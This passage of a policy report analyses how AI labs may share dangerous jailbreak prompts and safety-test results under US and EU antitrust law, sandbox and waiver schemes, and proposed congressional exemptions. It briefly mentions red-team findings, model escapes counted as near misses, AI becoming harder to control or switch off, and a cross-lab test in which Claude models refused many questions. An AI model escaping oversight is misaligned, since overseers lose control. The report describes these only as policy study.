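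### Complaints in Utah's legal-services sandbox

Utah's Supreme Court opened a sandbox in 2020 for new kinds of legal business, including some that use people who aren't lawyers to provide services. The court counted complaints, a more direct measure of harm than the financial study used.

The early figures come from *Data from Utah’s Sandbox Shows Extraordinary Promise, Refutes Fears of Harm*, published by IAALS, a legal reform institute at the University of Denver. Above the Law's *Legal Reforms In Utah & Arizona Made Law Better* (2022) gives figures to June 2022, and IAALS's *Utah Sandbox Evaluation* extends them to January 2024.

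| Period ending | Services | Complaints | Complaints about harm | Services per complaint about harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early figures | Over 3,000 | About 3 | 2 | About 1,500 |
| June 2022 | About 23,350 | 11 | 6 | 3,892 |
| January 2024 | Over 76,000 | 14 | 9 | About 8,400 |

The last row works out at about 0.012% of services, slightly more than the "fewer than 0.01%" that IAALS gives. These numbers are low, and LawSites' *Comprehensive Study of Regulatory Reform Finds It Is Driving Substantial Innovation* (2022) reports that a 2022 study found the sandbox did not attract substantially more complaints than lawyers did.

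However, clients can complain only about harm they notice. The Utah State Bar's *Sandbox Complaint Form* lists three kinds of harm: a wrong or inappropriate legal result, a right that the client failed to use because of ignorance or bad advice, and a service that the client did not need. Someone who never learns that they had a right to compensation will not complain about losing it. IAALS also cites three audits of service quality, which found no material harm. Audits can catch mistakes that clients miss, so these audits are better evidence than the complaint rate.

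The results also mostly concern people working with lawyers. LawSites' *Five Years After Reform, Stanford Study Offers Comprehensive Look at Legal Innovation* (2025) describes the use of technology as more modest than the sandbox's potential suggested, and IAALS found that the share of delivery models involving lawyers had risen from 72% to 79%. A low complaint rate under those conditions is weak evidence of how safely an AI system could give legal advice on its own.

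The sandbox's monthly reports are still a better model for legislators than the 2024 slides. The Utah Office of Legal Services Innovation's *Innovation Office Monthly Report* for December 2021 shows 33 authorised businesses, three of which had withdrawn, and only 13 that reported data that month. It also shows that the court had refused no applications, eight were on hold over referral fees, and nine were inactive or withdrawn. Readers can see how much information is missing and which issue is delaying applicants.

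### What to count in safety research

The standard measures would make useful safety research look pointless. If the lab with the dangerous prompts had a waiver under Cruz's bill, it would report no consumers, jobs or revenue. A report to legislators should instead cover whether dangerous findings reached the right people sooner, and what happened next.

| Measure | How to count it | How it could mislead |
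|---|---|---|
| Time saved | Days from finding a fault to the last approved recipient getting it, compared with the usual licence time | A few easy cases could hide one long delay, so the report should give the longest as well as the typical time |
| Findings shared | The number at each level of severity, and how many recipients could act on them | A lab could split one finding into ten |
| Defects fixed | Faults that someone other than the developer has retested after repair | A model may refuse the original prompts but answer slightly different ones |
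| Near misses | Each escape by a model, plus each leak of a dangerous file | An increase may only mean that labs are reporting more honestly |
| Refusals | Each refused application, with the reason and any alternative the regulator offered | Applicants who give up early never appear, so withdrawals need counting too |

A hypothetical entry for the lab might record that three approved recipients had the prompts within two days, while an export licence could have taken a month. It might add that the rival repaired its model in a week, the evaluator confirmed the repair, and another company had not yet fixed the same fault. Such details would let a legislator judge whether the waiver had helped.

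Most schemes give refusals too little attention. Legislators need to know the reasons for refusals as well as the total, because the same total can call for different remedies. An agency might refuse five similar requests because a statute leaves it no choice, which only the legislature can fix, or because nobody on its staff understands biology, in which case the agency needs to hire biologists.

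A regulator can also save time by making the process less safe, and it will look fast if it approves recipients without checking them. The report should therefore list leaks and near misses beside the number of days, so that nobody can present one without the other.

### Telling legislators about dangerous findings

Publishing the lab's prompts in a report could do as much damage as publishing them anywhere else. Cruz's bill would require OSTP's annual report to include all programme-related material from applicants and agencies, and the bill protects only commercial secrets. The special message would appear in the Congressional Record, which anyone can read. Texas's rule is safer because its department must keep confidential any "sensitive information" it obtains through the sandbox.

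To decide whether an export rule is too strict, legislators need to know how serious the danger was, who was warned, how long the rule delayed the warning and whether the fault still exists. They seldom need to see the prompts. Utah's update on Doctronic gives too little of this information. The office reported that outside testers found potential vulnerabilities to deliberate misuse, and that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. It could have added how many weaknesses there were, how serious each was and how many the company had fixed, without helping an attacker.

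A regulator could write two versions of each report. The public version would contain the counts, the reasons for refusals and a general description of the harm. A confidential version, for a few legislators and staff with security clearance, would name the models and explain why any fault had not been fixed, but it could still leave out the prompts. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee already does something similar. It sees secret material and uses asterisks to mark the passages removed from its public reports, so readers know that something is missing.

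Publishing even the number of unrepaired faults can help attackers. If the public version showed that one serious biological fault remained open, attackers would know it was worth looking for. The regulator could withhold that figure until developers had repaired the fault, up to a fixed time limit. The limit matters for downloadable models because a developer cannot recall every copy, and some faults will never be fully repaired.

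Secrecy also lets a regulator hide its own mistakes. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could compare the two versions and state publicly whether the short one was fair. A legislature without such an auditor could appoint a scientist from outside the regulator to do this.

### When a waiver ends

Under Cruz's bill, a company that stops a test early must report to OSTP 30 days beforehand on how it has protected consumers from harm. This makes sense for a product that people depend on. For research, the main concern is what participants still hold and what work they have left unfinished. If the lab's waiver expired before its rival had repaired its model, the lab might need a new licence to send the prompts that check the repair.

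An agreement for safety research should therefore let participants finish repairs and retests they have already started, much as US health officials gave doctors 90 days to stop using unapproved video apps. Participants would then delete the dangerous files or move them to approved storage. The final step would be a report modelled on the one required by Utah's general sandbox, which is separate from the state's AI programme. Participants in that sandbox must submit a report within 30 days of leaving that covers harm to consumers, legal action and complaints, according to FindLaw. A research version would also list unresolved faults and name who is responsible for each.

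Cruz's bill also has a sunset clause, which would end the programme itself 12 years after OSTP opens it unless Congress renews it. Companies could renew a waiver for up to ten years, but those that received one after the programme's second year could not use the full term. The Utah Legislature (2024) also attached a sunset clause to its AI programme, while the Texas sandbox has no end date.

Twelve years is too long for research on systems that change every few months, because a regulator could still be relying on precautions designed for much weaker models. But a very short programme could lapse through inattention while a lab was still warning others. Three years would be a reasonable compromise, with an independent evaluation due at the end of the second year so that legislators have time to read it before they vote.

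## What competing labs may share under present antitrust law

None of the waivers and sandboxes described so far would change antitrust law, so the lab with the dangerous prompts has to decide what it may tell its rivals under current law. It can probably send the prompts with little risk. It should be more careful with test results on its unreleased model, and it should not share its launch date.

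### How courts judge agreements between rivals

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits "every contract, combination ... or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Taken literally, this would outlaw ordinary business partnerships, so since 1911 the Supreme Court has applied it only to unreasonable restraints. Section 1 covers only agreements, so a lab that decides alone may postpone its own model for as long as it likes.

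Agreements between rivals to fix prices, limit output or divide up customers are illegal per se, which means courts condemn them without considering any benefits. Prosecutors can treat these agreements as crimes, and individuals face up to ten years in prison.

Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which has three steps:

1. The person suing must show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a particular market, for instance by raising prices or lowering quality.
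2. If they succeed, the companies must show that the agreement also helps competition, for instance by making a better product possible.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that the companies could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way.

A case about the lab's prompts would probably fail at the first step, because a rival cannot use a list of prompts to raise prices or predict a launch. If the case reached the second step, a safety defence would be weaker than the lab might expect. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

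The case still worries antitrust specialists. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, one expert cited the case to argue that agencies may not offset harm to competition with other kinds of benefits. A lab could not defend joint testing by arguing that competition itself is too dangerous, but it could still argue that the testing gives customers a more reliable chatbot, since antitrust law recognises better quality as a benefit.

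### What makes an exchange of information risky

Rivals can break Section 1 by exchanging information even if they never agree on a price. A company that knows its competitor will not launch anything before spring has less reason to hurry or to offer a discount. Courts apply the rule of reason to an exchange on its own, but they may also treat it as evidence of a secret price-fixing agreement, which is illegal per se.

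*Todd v. Exxon* (2001) is a useful guide to how judges tell harmless exchanges from harmful ones. Fourteen oil companies had shared data on what they paid their professional staff, and an employee claimed that this held salaries down. The appeals court let the case proceed after looking at several features of the data, which apply to AI labs as follows:

- **Strategic or routine.** Information is strategic if it would change how a rival competes. A launch plan is strategic, while the settings of a common testing program are routine.
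- **Current or old.** Last year's computing costs tell a rival less than next quarter's budget. Information about the future is the most sensitive.
- **Company-specific or aggregated.** An average hides individual companies only if enough of them contribute. Suppose two labs give an intermediary the number of weeks until their next launch, and the average is 10. A lab that reported 6 can work out that the other reported 14.

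The US antitrust agencies' enforcement statements for health care, first issued in 1993, set numerical thresholds for sharing information. They protected a survey if a third party ran it, the data were more than three months old, and at least five companies contributed to each figure, with none accounting for more than 25%. The agencies withdrew the statements in 2023. Frontier labs would have struggled to meet these conditions anyway, because there are so few labs and a warning may be useless after three months.

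Judges also consider how concentrated the market is and whether the information is public. Both factors count against safety research. A handful of companies make the most capable models, and when information might help someone make a weapon, lawyers cannot give their usual advice to publish it.

| Item | Antitrust risk | Reason | Safer way to share it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dangerous prompt | Low | It is technical and reveals almost nothing about the sender's business | Send the prompt and a description of the fault, without comments on the rival's plans |
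| An incident report | Low, if edited | The cause and the repair are technical, but a full report may mention customers, costs or a delayed launch | Remove the commercial details before sending it |
| Test results on a released model | Low | Rivals can buy access and run many of the same tests | Share the method as well, so that others can check the results |
| Test results on an unreleased model | Medium to high | They show how good the next product is and suggest when it will be ready | Let an outside evaluator hold the results and pass on only the fault |
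| A release date | High | Rivals could use it to time their own launches, and an agreement on dates could count as limiting output | Do not share it privately |
| A price | Highest | A current or future price helps rivals to match each other, and a court may infer price-fixing | Do not share it |

These ratings describe typical exchanges, but an exchange's purpose can change its rating. If two labs swapped results on released models to decide which would serve hospitals, they would be dividing up customers.

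### The 2014 statement on cybersecurity

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both enforce federal antitrust law. Their joint statement of April 2014 is the closest thing to official guidance on the lab's prompts. According to Mondaq's summary, the statement covers technical information, such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it, and distinguishes this from information about prices, output, customers, costs and strategic plans.

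The statement built on a letter that the Justice Department sent in 2000 to the Electric Power Research Institute. The institute wanted energy companies to warn each other about weaknesses in their computer systems, and promised that the companies would not exchange prices, capacity or future plans. An agreement among AI labs could copy that promise almost word for word.

A prompt that gets past a model's guardrails resembles a software weakness, especially if it makes the model write malicious code. A prompt that produces advice on growing a pathogen is not a cyber threat in the ordinary sense. The agencies' reasoning applies to it equally well, because the information is just as technical and the warning just as valuable, but the lab's lawyers would still be relying on an analogy to cyber threats.

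In September 2026 the Justice Department was considering updating antitrust rules to cover threats from AI, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, a Bloomberg report in Spanish. One sentence in such an update could remove the doubt about biological prompts.

### The research-venture act

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects joint research more firmly than the 2014 statement does, because it binds courts and private plaintiffs. Congress passed the first version in 1984, when it feared that antitrust law was holding back American technology. The act has two main effects:

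- Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason, so nobody can treat it as illegal per se. The act's definition of a joint venture is broad, and Felstead notes that it includes experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research information.
- If the participants notify the government, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses instead of three times that amount. Either side may also recover legal fees in some circumstances.

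The participants notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, stating who they are and what the venture is for. The government then publishes a short notice in the Federal Register. The notice can describe joint testing for biological risks without including any test prompts. MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, including one for safety, has filed such notifications.

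The act does not protect companies that share information about costs, sales or prices unless their research reasonably requires it, and it excludes agreements to restrict output. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* therefore describes the protection as partial.

Just Security raises a more practical objection. Researchers who need to warn a rival today have no time to negotiate a contract, and they cannot notify the government without one. This is a good reason not to rely on the act for an isolated warning, but it doesn't rule out a standing agreement. Several labs could sign one contract for sharing dangerous prompts, notify the government once, and use the contract for every later discovery that fits its terms.

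### Business review letters

A business review letter would give the lab an answer about its own plan. The Justice Department's regulations set out the procedure:

1. The companies write to the head of the Antitrust Division and describe what they propose to do. The division will not review something they are already doing.
2. They provide the relevant documents. The division can ask for more and make its own enquiries, for instance with customers.
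3. The division may state that it has no present intention to sue, warn that it might, or decline to give a view.
4. The department publishes the request and its reply. It normally opens the supporting documents to the public within 30 days, but companies can ask it to keep sensitive material confidential.

A favourable reply, like the consumer finance bureau's no-action letters, leaves others, including the FTC, free to sue, and the division can later reverse its position. But according to the regulations, the division has never brought a criminal case against a company that had fully disclosed its plan and received a favourable reply.

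The Justice Department can work much faster than usual. In March 2020, it and the FTC promised to answer requests about public health within seven calendar days of receiving all the necessary information. In April the department cleared a group of medical suppliers to work with the government on distributing protective equipment. In July it cleared six drug companies to share information about their capacity for making antibody treatments. The companies promised not to exchange prices or production costs.

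The drug companies' letter is a particularly helpful precedent because manufacturing capacity is far more sensitive than a list of prompts. The department accepted the exchange because the companies shared only the information they needed to make more medicine.

The seven-day promise had a loophole because the seven days began only once the file was complete. The department could close this loophole for AI safety requests by publishing a one-page form and treating a submitted form as complete unless staff objected within a day. As with a waiver, one request should cover all exchanges of the same kind.

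### The withdrawn guidelines

Until December 2024, companies could also consult the Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which the two agencies issued in 2000. The guidelines explained how officials would analyse joint ventures and described "safety zones" in which they would not normally object. One zone covered collaborations whose participants held no more than 20% of each affected market. Another covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could compete with it. Neither zone covered agreements that were illegal per se.

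The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Withdraw Guidelines for Collaboration Among Competitors* (2024) gives the agencies' reasons for the withdrawal. The guidelines did not reflect 24 years of court decisions, relied on other policies the agencies had already abandoned, and did not address technologies such as AI. The agencies also thought the safety zones might have no basis in the statutes. They advised companies to read the statutes and case law instead. In a footnote, they kept the 2014 cybersecurity statement in force.

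Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal as an FTC commissioner, later became the commission's chairman. On February 23, 2026, the agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, asked for the safe harbors back in its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), arguing that they reduce compliance costs. Another group, ICLE, suggested protecting research collaborations below a 25% market share, according to *The “Safety” Cartel* in the newsletter AI Central.

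An antitrust safety zone limited by market share would not help much with AI safety. The labs whose models pose the greatest risks are also likely to have the largest shares, so the zone could exclude the most useful exchanges. Protection should depend instead on what the labs exchange, and could cover prompts, descriptions of faults and methods of repair regardless of the companies' size.

The comment period closed in May, and the agencies do not appear to have published new guidelines by early December. Experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's November survey were still asking for guidance. The Justice Department did publish AI guidance on December 3, but describes it as being for prosecutors who evaluate companies' compliance programmes (Department of Justice, 2026). According to *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI* (Smalley, 2026), the nine-page memo deals with matters such as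 how companies detect and correct problems with their AI, which are separate from what a lab may tell a competitor.

Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the agencies signalled a continued focus on companies that share competitively sensitive information. A cautious lawyer could reasonably notice that these warnings came twelve years after the reassurance.

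### The same exchange under EU law

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies coordinate without a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that European enforcers emphasise this broad reach in their work on pricing software. A lab could break the rule by receiving a single email containing a rival's secret launch date, because the law presumes that a company takes account of what it learns unless it distances itself. A lab that receives such an email should reply that it does not want the information and report the message to its lawyers.

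EU law is more permissive toward joint research. A 2023 regulation exempts many research agreements between competitors with a combined market share of no more than 25%. Companies above that threshold can still defend an agreement if it brings benefits that consumers share, restricts nothing unnecessarily and leaves enough competition. Sharing the prompts would probably cause no more legal difficulty than in the United States. These rules also apply to conduct abroad that affects competition in the EU, so American labs need to consider them.

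### The 2025 tests by OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results in August. Anthropic tested four OpenAI models, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each company relaxed some of its external safeguards for the other's tests. In one test for false statements, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's models answered more often but made more mistakes.

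Both companies were already selling these models, so the exchange revealed little about future products. Fear of regulators may have caused this limit, as Felstead suggests, but there are simpler explanations. Shortly before the results appeared, Anthropic had accused OpenAI of breaking its terms of service and cut off OpenAI's ordinary access to Claude, though it still allowed access for safety tests. A company in that position has good commercial reasons not to share an unreleased model.

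An outside evaluator could test two competing labs' unreleased models and tell each lab only about the faults the models share. This would avoid most of the antitrust risk and much of the commercial risk.

### Model copying and the Frontier Model Forum

The second case concerns distillation, training one model on another's answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google accuse Chinese companies of using deceptive accounts to do this on a large scale. In April 2026 the three began sharing information about it through the Frontier Model Forum, whose other members are Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. The Forum had announced an information-sharing agreement among its members a year earlier, but Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how it works.

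The information that would expose a copying campaign is mostly technical. It includes signs that accounts are connected, the sources of their traffic, and coded versions of prompts that let labs check for a match without revealing the text. Labs benefit from sharing this information because each sees only part of a campaign.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, later testified that antitrust concerns had made members cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation. Just Security quotes him as saying they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". The distinction between identifying and countering makes legal sense, because if one lab tells another that an account looks suspicious, each can still decide alone whether to close it. But if they agree to refuse the same customers, the customers could call it a group boycott, which courts sometimes treat as illegal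 per se.

Officials did little to reassure the labs. In an interview reported in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026), Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Antitrust Division, was open to "creative solutions". He declined to comment on the labs' partnership, except to say that the division monitors the field, so the labs could not tell from the interview whether the partnership was lawful.

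### Project Glasswing and the companies outside it

Project Glasswing raises a different concern, about who is excluded. Anthropic gave a group of partners access to Mythos Preview, a model exceptionally good at finding security weaknesses, so that they could repair important systems before attackers had similar tools. According to AI Central's summary, an April article in ProMarket argued that this arrangement might breach Section 1 and accused AI companies of exaggerating security risks to justify restricting access to their models.

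The legal argument depends on who chose the project's members. A company acting alone may generally choose its customers, so Anthropic could refuse access to a security firm it did not trust. An antitrust case against Anthropic would be stronger if its partners had helped decide which of their own competitors to exclude. An excluded firm might lose business to a rival whose access helped it find weaknesses faster, even if everyone involved wanted to prevent attacks.

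Secrecy was part of the project's purpose, though, because opening it to everyone would have given attackers the model too. Anthropic could reduce the risk by publishing the criteria for admission, applying them without consulting its partners, and sending urgent findings to affected companies outside the group. The Forum should also send warnings about dangerous prompts to companies outside its membership, because startups cannot currently get them as members and their models may have the same faults.

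### Does fear of antitrust law really stop labs from sharing?

Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine "whether and how AI labs can collaborate on safety standards". Just Security reports that employees of leading labs often say in private that their lawyers' caution is a central reason for the lack of cooperation. Meserole's testimony is better evidence than either, because he spoke under his own name about a specific conversation that had not happened. But he represents the labs, which would benefit from looser rules.

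Enforcers from both parties doubt that antitrust law prevents labs from working together on safety. According to Mondaq, Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Antitrust Division under President Biden, said genuine safety work needs no exemption "because the antitrust laws don't prohibit that kind of work". Stanley Woodward, the division's head in September 2026, also suggested that existing law was sufficient. He offered a meeting to any lab with a concern and said none had asked for one.

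The labs' conduct partly supports the enforcers. In the same week, Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that the company had already been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, Perfil reports. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption to begin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. By early October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about an exemption, but it was a broad one for slowing development, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

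But former enforcers know the law better than they know what happens inside a lab, and they cannot promise that nobody will sue. Also in September, four subscribers to AI services filed a proposed class action against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They based it largely on public statements about slowing development, so it is little evidence of the danger of sharing a prompt, but it shows how quickly private plaintiffs can act without the agencies.

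The enforcers are probably right about the prompts, but the labs have a better case about unreleased models and joint action against copying. Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, takes a similar position in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, arguing that existing routes leave labs more room than the debate suggests. To settle the question, a lab could request a business review letter on a specific exchange. If the department refused or took six months to reply, the argument for changing the law would be much stronger.

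### How to run an exchange safely

Labs can reduce the risk further by exchanging files through a neutral intermediary, which removes commercial details and passes on the rest. This is the most useful precaution, but it does not make an unlawful exchange lawful. The oil companies in *Todd v. Exxon* used a consultant to compile their salary data, and the court still let the case go ahead. The intermediary has to be willing to withhold information from the labs that fund it, which is a reason to prefer an independent evaluator to the Forum for results on unreleased models.

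Live conversations are riskier than files because people wander off the subject. The labs should agree on a written agenda beforehand, have an antitrust lawyer attend and keep a record. If the rival's researcher asks whether the lab will hold back its next model until the fault is repaired, the lawyer should stop the discussion. The answer would reveal a release plan and could look like the start of an agreement, even though the question is natural and may be the most important one for safety.

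Participants should work on safety and have no role in pricing, sales or launch decisions. Companies planning a merger already use such "clean teams" to examine each other's confidential information. The separation is harder in AI because safety staff often help decide when a model is ready. A lab could send researchers who know about the fault but not the launch schedule. Any commercial information should be removed from their notes before the notes go to the engineers who will repair the model.

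Each lab must then make its own decisions about repairs, prices and launches. It should record its reasons so it can later prove it did not follow a common plan.

A large lab can do all this, but a startup with 20 employees may have one person who both runs safety tests and sets prices. The intermediary could send the startup a finished warning with the prompt, a description of the fault and a suggested repair, and ask only for confirmation of receipt. The startup would learn what it needs to protect its users without joining a meeting or revealing its own plans.

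## Proposed antitrust exemptions and the dispute over them

Current antitrust law probably lets an AI lab share dangerous prompts with a rival, but it gives little protection to labs that agree to delay their models. In 2026, members of both the House and Senate proposed exemptions that would cover both activities. American law already has two precedents for such an exemption, one with almost no government supervision and one with a great deal.

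### Two existing models

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share technical signs of a cyberattack, and help each other prevent or investigate one, without breaching antitrust law. They don't need anyone's approval, but they must remove personal details they know are unrelated to the threat. The Act does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, dividing up a market, or exchanging prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition.

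The lab could not rely on the Act, because biological prompts may not count as a cyber threat under it. The same doubt applies to the agencies' 2014 statement.

As of early December 2026, the Act was due to expire on December 11. Its original ten-year term ended on September 30, 2025, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, and Congress has since passed extensions. It lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*, 2026). Companies keep their protection for anything they shared while the Act was in force, but a lawyer can hardly approve a two-year sharing programme under a law that expires within days.

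The Defense Production Act of 1950, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence, lets competitors cooperate only under close supervision. Its procedure for "voluntary agreements" has four main steps:

1. An official acting for the president finds a threat to national defence and calls the companies together. A government official chairs the meetings, antitrust officials can attend, and the government keeps a verbatim transcript.
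2. The official certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary.
3. The Attorney General consults the chair of the FTC and decides whether an arrangement less harmful to competition would work. If one would, the agreement cannot take effect.
4. The agreement expires after five years unless the government renews it.

Companies that keep to an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure for medical supplies during the pandemic. It held a public meeting in May 2020, and the agreement took effect that August. Three months is far too long to wait to share a list of prompts, but it might be acceptable for a plan to slow AI training over several years. The Act defines national defence broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure, so a president could probably apply it to some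 AI risks. But companies could not start the procedure unless the government was willing.

### The two texts before Congress

In June, Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, proposed an exemption for AI companies as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill (Latta 2026, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*). In July, Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced a separate bill in the Senate, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*.

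The texts share much of their wording. Each would exempt exchanges of information or assistance about certain AI risks, and cooperation to reduce those risks by delaying or limiting AI. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so one lab could lend engineers to another to finish a repair. Outside evaluators and universities would qualify as well as companies.

Both texts cover six risks:

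- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, or companies they control, steal or secretly develop AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health.
- AI becomes much harder for people to monitor, control or switch off.
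- AI improves itself in a way that could lead to any of these dangers.
- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model, for example by copying it or tampering with it, and this could lead to one of these dangers or benefits one of the four countries.

Labs could not use either exemption to compare how their chatbots respond to suicidal users, or whether the chatbots give worse medical advice to some ethnic groups. These comparisons carry little antitrust risk anyway if the labs discuss only the chatbots' faults.

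| | Schiff-Banks bill | Latta amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What companies may do about delays | Coordinate or sign agreements | Exchange information or assistance to coordinate strategies |
| How much they may pursue other aims | Only an insubstantial part of the action | Only an insubstantial part of the use of the information or assistance |
| Who receives notice of a delay | The head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division | The Attorney General and the FTC |
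| Who can seek an injunction under the exemption | The Attorney General | The Attorney General or the FTC |
| What defeats the exemption | The companies fail to prove their defence; or, for an injunction, the Attorney General shows that their conduct would probably increase the listed risks overall | The companies fail to prove their defence, or either agency determines that they are acting in bad faith or being unreasonably anticompetitive |

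#### "Exclusive purpose"

Both texts require an "exclusive purpose" but tolerate an insubstantial amount of something else. Suppose a lab delays a model partly to fix a biological fault and partly because it is short of chips. Under the Senate bill, a court would have to decide how much the shortage contributed to the delay. Latta's definition depends instead on how the companies used the information they exchanged, so the shortage might not matter if nobody used that information to deal with it.

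Neither text defines "insubstantial". Almost every safety decision at a lab also affects its costs or sales, so a court that read the word strictly could decide that the exemption covers very little.

#### Controls on recipients

A company that receives information would have to use it for AI security and have "reasonable internal controls" to limit other uses. A sender would not automatically lose its protection if a recipient misused the information, which is sensible because the sender cannot supervise a rival's staff.

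Both texts leave the courts to decide what "reasonable" means. A large lab could give the file to a clean team, but a startup too small to have one could lose the exemption by accepting a useful warning.

#### Who has to prove what

The exemption is an affirmative defence, so the company must raise it and show that it probably acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption covers. A judge would often need evidence of the company's motives before deciding, so the company might have to hand over internal messages and let lawyers question its staff. The exemption would therefore do more to help a company win a lawsuit than to prevent one.

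It would also cover state antitrust law, provided that it is consistent with federal law. This would give labs some protection from state attorneys general.

#### When the government can step in

Under the Senate bill, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop even a sincere agreement, and would only need to show that it was likely to make the listed risks worse overall. This could happen if, for instance, three careful labs stopped work and let a careless one take the lead.

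Latta's amendment gives officials more power over the exemption. If the Attorney General or the FTC determines that companies are acting in bad faith or "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts", the companies have no immunity. The wording does not require a court to agree, and it is unclear whether the companies would lose protection for what they have already done. New officials could perhaps expose a lab to private claims for triple damages over an exchange that their predecessors accepted.

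### What the texts leave out

Companies that wanted to delay AI would have to send a written notice describing the risk and the scope of the restriction. The notice would not need to include evidence of the risk, an end date or the conditions for resuming work. The companies could begin the restriction as soon as they sent the notice, without approval, whereas parties to a large merger normally have to wait 30 days while the antitrust agencies examine their plans.

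The government would have to keep the notice from the public. Secrecy makes sense for the description of an unrepaired fault, but not for the companies' names or how long the restriction will last, because customers can hardly challenge an agreement they don't know about. The texts also allow officials to use a notice only to seek an injunction. Read literally, this limit would prevent the Justice Department from passing on a warning about a dangerous model to the government's own AI testers.

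Both texts also leave a gap in their limits on price-fixing and boycotts. They bar companies from using the information-sharing exemption to fix prices, divide up or monopolise a market, organise a boycott, or exchange price or cost information, but they do not apply this bar to agreements on delays. If several labs agreed to withhold their strongest models from a particular security firm, they could call it a limit on deployment. The firm could not rely on the bar against boycotts and would have to challenge the labs' motives instead.

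The bar is also shorter than the one in the 2015 Act because it leaves out customer lists and plans for future competition. The omission may be deliberate, since labs cannot arrange a delay without discussing their plans. But it also applies to ordinary warnings, which seldom need to include a launch date.

Neither text has a sunset clause or requires a report to Congress. An agreement to limit training could continue long after the models it covered were obsolete, and legislators might never learn how many such agreements existed.

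Congress could fix most of these omissions without rewriting the exemptions. A short waiting period, with an exception for emergencies, would let officials object before the labs stopped work. The government could publish a summary of each agreement, as it does for joint research ventures, while keeping the details of the fault secret. Each agreement could lapse after six months unless the companies supplied new evidence that the risk remained, and Congress could receive an annual report on how many were in force.

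### The lab's prompts under the Senate bill

The lab's prompts would qualify because they could substantially help someone develop a biological weapon. The lab could send them to its rival and the outside evaluator today without notifying anyone. Both recipients would need internal controls and could use the prompts only for AI security.

An antitrust claim over the prompts would probably fail anyway, but the bill would add a defence that works against private plaintiffs.

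The bill would matter more for test results on the lab's unreleased model. Results showing how often the model gives dangerous biological advice could help the rival look for the same fault. The model's general coding score would not help with that, so sharing it would suggest another motive. The rival would lose the exemption if it used the results to time its own launch.

The launch date is the most difficult item. The lab might explain that the repair is urgent because it plans to launch in three weeks. The Senate bill does not expressly prohibit this, but the lab would have to convince a court that it revealed the date only to get the fault repaired. It could have achieved the same result without revealing the date by asking for a reply within two weeks.

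The exemption would not relax any other law, so the lab's export and privacy problems would remain, and EU competition law would still apply.

### An agreement to pause training

Suppose the rival replies that both labs should stop training more capable models until they have fixed the fault. This proposal is much riskier under current antitrust law than the prompts. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warns that a court could treat it as illegal per se, because a pause in training delays products and so limits output.

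How the labs organise the pause affects the risk. Felstead examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops work on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Everyone resumes after investigating the danger and meeting agreed safety thresholds. The labs could organise this in several ways:

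- **Each lab decides for itself.** This carries little antitrust risk, because there is no agreement. But a lab that stops alone may simply lose its lead.
- **Each lab signs a contract with the same auditor.** The auditor runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This is easier to defend, although one lab's failure would still stop another lab's work, much as a direct agreement would.
- **The labs sign an agreement with each other.** This carries the greatest risk, because they have promised to limit what they supply.

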